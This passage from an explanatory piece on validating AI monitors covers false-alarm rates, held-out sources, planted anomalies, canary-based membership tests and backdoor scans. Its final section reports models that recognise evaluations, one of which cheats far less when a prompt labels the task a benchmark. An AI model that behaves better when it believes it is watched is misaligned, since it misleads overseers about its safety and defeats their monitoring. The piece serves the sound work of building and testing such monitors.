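If a detector's true false-alarm rate is 0.1%, the probability that it raises no alarms on 3,000 independent normal cases is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. A tester who sees no alarms in 3,000 such cases can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%. In general, a tester who sees no alarms in n such cases can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n.

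Even a good detector will often fail this check. One with a true alarm rate of 0.05%, half the limit, has a 78% chance of raising at least one alarm in 3,000 cases. A tester can allow some alarms by using more cases, as long as the tester fixes the number of cases and the number of alarms allowed in advance.

| False alarms allowed | Normal cases needed to support a rate below 0.1% | Chance that a detector with a true rate of 0.05% passes |
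|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 22% |
| 1 | 4,750 | 31% |
| 5 | 10,600 | 56% |
| 10 | 17,000 | 76% |

When a test judges a whole model or provider, each model or provider counts as one case. Nobody has the 3,000 clean fine-tunes an auditor would need to show directly that a backdoor scan's false-alarm rate is below 0.1%.

### Holding out whole sources

These numbers are for independent cases, but transcripts from one source have a lot in common. They may share a customer's template, a topic, a language or a system prompt, and a shared feature that causes one false alarm will probably cause others.

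Suppose a tester collects 100 honest transcripts from each of 30 customers. Suppose also that 2% of all customers use a template that makes the detector flag half of their transcripts, and that the detector never flags anyone else's. The overall false-alarm rate is then 1%. But there is a 55% chance that none of the 30 customers uses the template, in which case the tester sees no alarms in 3,000 transcripts and concludes that the rate is below 0.1%. Adding more transcripts from the same customers wouldn't help, because a sample of 30 customers without the problem only supports the claim that fewer than about 10% of all customers have it.

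A tester can get a fairer estimate of the false alarm rate by holding out whole sources, such as customers. The tester leaves out one customer, sets the threshold with the others' transcripts, counts false alarms on the customer left out, and repeats this for every customer. A random split of the transcripts would put every customer in both halves, so it would only measure false alarms on customers whose transcripts helped set the threshold. The jailbreak detectors calibrated on Dolly show how large the difference between familiar and new sources can be.

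For API audits, the tester should hold out whole serving setups, such as a type of chip or a provider's default settings. For backdoor scans, the tester should hold out whole training recipes. Holding out the models trained at the lower learning rate would have revealed the problem behind Khilar's two false alarms.

Eklund and colleagues used a cleaning program already trained on other scans to remove artifacts from the brain scans, such as the signal from the vein. Combined with a two-sided test, the program brought the permutation test's false-positive rate to about 5% in Beijing and Cambridge. In Oulu, where the voxels were at least twice as large, the program didn't work until they retrained it on scans from that site. A tester who checked only Beijing and Cambridge would have approved the program for general use.

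The tester should report the rate for each source as well as the average. Even then, the tester can't use held-out sources to predict the rate for a source unlike any in the collection.

### What the p-values of normal cases look like

A tester can check the whole shape of a baseline, rather than just one threshold as when counting alarms, with a histogram of p-values from new normal cases. If the baseline is right, each tenth of the range from 0 to 1 holds about 10% of the p-values. We calculated how the baseline errors described earlier would change these percentages, using p-values that are small for high scores.

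| Error in the baseline | p below 0.1 | p from 0.4 to 0.6 | p above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| Assumed mean too low by 0.5 | 22% | 18% | 4% |
| Assumed spread too small (1 instead of 1.33) | 17% | 15% | 17% |
| Assumed spread too large (1.33 instead of 1) | 4% | 26% | 4% |
| True tails heavier than assumed | 9% | 22% | 9% |

A slope in the histogram of p-values suggests a wrong mean. A U shape suggests that the assumed spread is too small, and a hump in the middle suggests that it is too large. Heavy tails barely change the histogram, even though they triple the number of false alarms at a nominal false-alarm rate of 0.1%. To find them, the tester has to count the very small p-values separately, which takes thousands of cases.

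A histogram of live traffic is harder to interpret because a narrow spike near 0 could come from a few real anomalies or from a few normal cases of an unfamiliar kind. The tester can only find out which by reviewing those cases.

The histogram also has to show the p-values that the final decision uses. Eklund and colleagues compared the scores of single voxels with the theoretical baseline and found a close match for all but one of the software tools. The same tools reported far too many false clusters because the baseline was wrong about how voxels vary together, which a histogram of single voxels can't show. A drift monitor could have the same problem if its individual scores fit the baseline but are correlated within a batch. The tester should run the monitor on many normal batches and plot one p-value per batch.

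### Planting anomalies

A detector that never raises an alarm passes every check on normal data, so the tester also needs to measure how well it detects anomalies. One way is to plant known anomalies in ordinary traffic, such as transcripts of known lies or responses from a cheaper model, and count how many the detector flags at the threshold in use. The operator must label the planted examples to keep them out of later calibration sets.

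Measuring detection usually takes fewer cases than certifying a strict false-alarm rate. If the detector catches 50 of 100 independent planted anomalies of one kind, its detection rate for that kind is probably between 40% and 60%. Planting anomalies of different strengths also shows how large an anomaly has to be for the detector to flag it. Repeating the test after every recalibration would reveal a fault like the one in Tehabsim and colleagues' Mistral test, where the false-alarm rate stayed on target while detection collapsed.

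Testing with planted anomalies only shows that the detector catches similar ones. The activation probe that Cooney and colleagues tested would have looked good if the planted anomalies had been prompted lies, but it was close to useless on models trained to lie. A tester should therefore hold out whole kinds of anomaly as well as whole sources of normal data.

### Recalibrating until the alarms stop

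Treating flagged cases as normal, adding them to the calibration set and computing a new threshold can disable a detector after a single round. A team may be tempted to do this when the detector raises too many alarms.

The earlier lie detector's scores average 0 on honest answers and 3 on lies. If a team sets a 1% threshold from 1,000 honest answers, and the next 10,000 answers include 100 lies, the detector flags about 99 honest answers and 75 lies. The table shows what happens when the team adds flagged answers to the calibration set and recomputes the threshold.

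| What the team adds | New threshold | False-alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.33 | 1% | 75% |
| All 174 flagged answers | 4.2 | almost 0 | 12% |
| Only the 99 honest ones | 3.09 | 0.1% | 46% |

Even with perfect reviewers, the baseline is biased, because the team adds only honest answers that scored high. A random sample of recent traffic would avoid this bias, provided the team reviews every answer in it, whatever its score.

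Repeated attempts also weaken the check. A detector whose actual false-alarm rate is 0.1% has a 5% chance of passing the test on 3,000 cases. If a team tests ten such detectors, each on fresh data, the chance that at least one passes is 40%. Reusing the same normal cases is no better, because the team can adjust the detector until it fits them.

A team with a detector could fix the sources, the number of cases and the permitted number of alarms before it runs the check. Conover, Ryan and colleagues (2025), in *Objective study validity diagnostics*, recommend a similar practice for medical research, in which researchers choose pass marks for a study's design in advance and look at its results only if the design passes. They tried this on 11,716 analyses of negative controls. The average bias was 0.38 on a logarithmic scale, which corresponds to overstating or understating a risk by a factor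 of about 1.5. Only 13.9% of the analyses passed, and the estimated bias among those was zero, but the other 86% became unusable.

### When nobody can supply normal data

For some tests, normal cases don't exist. Membership inference asks whether a particular text was in a model's training data. A newspaper might use it to show that a company trained a model on one of the newspaper's articles, for example because the model predicts the article unusually well. The null hypothesis is that the company trained the model without the article. To measure the false-alarm rate, the newspaper would need many models trained in the same way but without the article. But it doesn't know the rest of the training data, and training even one large model would cost too much.

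*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that the usual substitutes for an exact baseline can't establish the false-alarm rate. One common substitute is articles published after the model's training ended. The model may predict these articles less well simply because they mention newer events.

A deeper problem is that the newspaper has only one model. Suppose half of all models trained without the article would predict it well by chance, while none would predict the later articles well. The newspaper would measure a false-alarm rate of zero on the later articles, but the real rate for this article would be 50%.

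A tester can get a substitute that matches the article more closely by comparing texts from just before and just after the end of training, but the result doesn't apply to older texts. The official end date may also be wrong, or the company may have collected that source much earlier, in which case the texts being tested were never in the training data.

A publisher can instead compare an article with unpublished drafts of it. But the final version is usually more polished, and its publication influences other texts. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling picked the name Harry Potter at random from a list that also included Leo Osborne. A model that wasn't trained on any part of the books would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability, because its training data would include reviews, encyclopedia articles and fan pages about him.

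### Creating the null by random choice

Zhang and colleagues recommend making the random choice before publication. A newspaper could add a random nine-digit number, called a canary, to each article, ideally hidden in the page's code where no reader will repeat it. To test a model later, the newspaper computes how well the model predicts the real number and every other number the newspaper could have chosen. It concludes that the model trained on the canary if the real number is among the k best predicted.

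If the model never saw the canary, the false-alarm rate is at most

k / N,

where N is the number of possible strings. The proof is short. Whatever the model is like, at most k of the N strings can be among its k best predicted. The newspaper picked its string at random, and the choice had no influence on the model, so the probability that it picked one of those k is at most k/N. The newspaper doesn't need to know anything about the training data or how other models would behave.

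If there are a billion possible numbers, the newspaper can test a random sample of them instead. If the real number ranks above 999 others drawn at random, the p-value is 1/1,000. This is the same calculation as a conformal p-value, but the tester's random draw guarantees exchangeability, which conformal calibration has to assume. The newspaper draws a separate number for each article, so it can also combine the ranks to add up weak evidence from many articles.

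The method only works for texts in which the owners hid a number beforehand. It misses a model that trained on the article without memorizing the number, and a company could remove hidden strings before training. These failures make detection less likely but don't raise the false-alarm rate.

Zhang and colleagues accept two other kinds of evidence. A publisher can watermark a text by using a random key to favor certain words, which a model trained on the text may favor too. Or the publisher can get the model to reproduce a long passage word for word, which would almost never happen by chance. Long passages involve no random draw that would give an exact rate, so the tester has to judge what chance could produce.

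Random assignment can also help in some model audits. An operator who still has last month's model can send each new request to the old or the new version at random. If the update changed nothing, the scores don't depend on which version got the request, so reshuffling the version labels gives a valid baseline for today's traffic. The operator could then tell a change in the model from a change in users' questions. This doesn't help with lie detection, because the tester can't randomly assign whether an answer is honest.

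### Models that recognize tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before their release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In 96% of runs in one AISI test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a report by the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技.

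A model that considers whether it is being tested doesn't always act differently as a result. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a narrower measure from Anthropic's audits. In 43% of transcripts, a judge that read the results of interpretability tools concluded that Mythos 5.2 had treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a choice. Cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the effect's size or direction.

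A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) placed two Anthropic models in an environment designed to tempt them to cheat. When a line at the start of the prompt identified the environment as part of a benchmark, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. Peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers only one environment.

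If a model behaves this way, an auditor who records the model's normal cheating rate as 7% will get a drift alarm when it cheats 34% of the time in deployment, even though the model hasn't changed. The auditor may also conclude before deployment that the model is safer than it is.

Honest answers may also score differently in tests than in deployment. Suppose their scores average 0.5 higher in tests, perhaps because a model that suspects it is being tested adds unusual caveats. A threshold set to flag 1% of honest answers in tests then flags only 0.24% in deployment, and detection of the lies in the earlier example falls from 75% to 57%. A shift in the opposite direction causes extra false alarms, as in the earlier example of a wrong mean.

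If the baseline came from tests, new normal cases and held-out sources that also came from tests wouldn't reveal how it differs from deployment, because the detector would flag the share of them it was set to flag. The best check is to compare the baseline with deployment traffic on ordinary tasks where people can verify the answers. If honest answers to similar questions score differently in the two settings, the tester should calibrate on the deployment traffic.

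A tester without such traffic can run the same prompts with and without a line that identifies them as a test, as peralice did, and compare the scores of honest answers. A difference shows that the baseline depends on what the model believes about its situation. Finding no difference is much weaker evidence that the baseline doesn't depend on this, because a model that already suspects a test in 96% of runs may behave as if it is being tested with or without the line.
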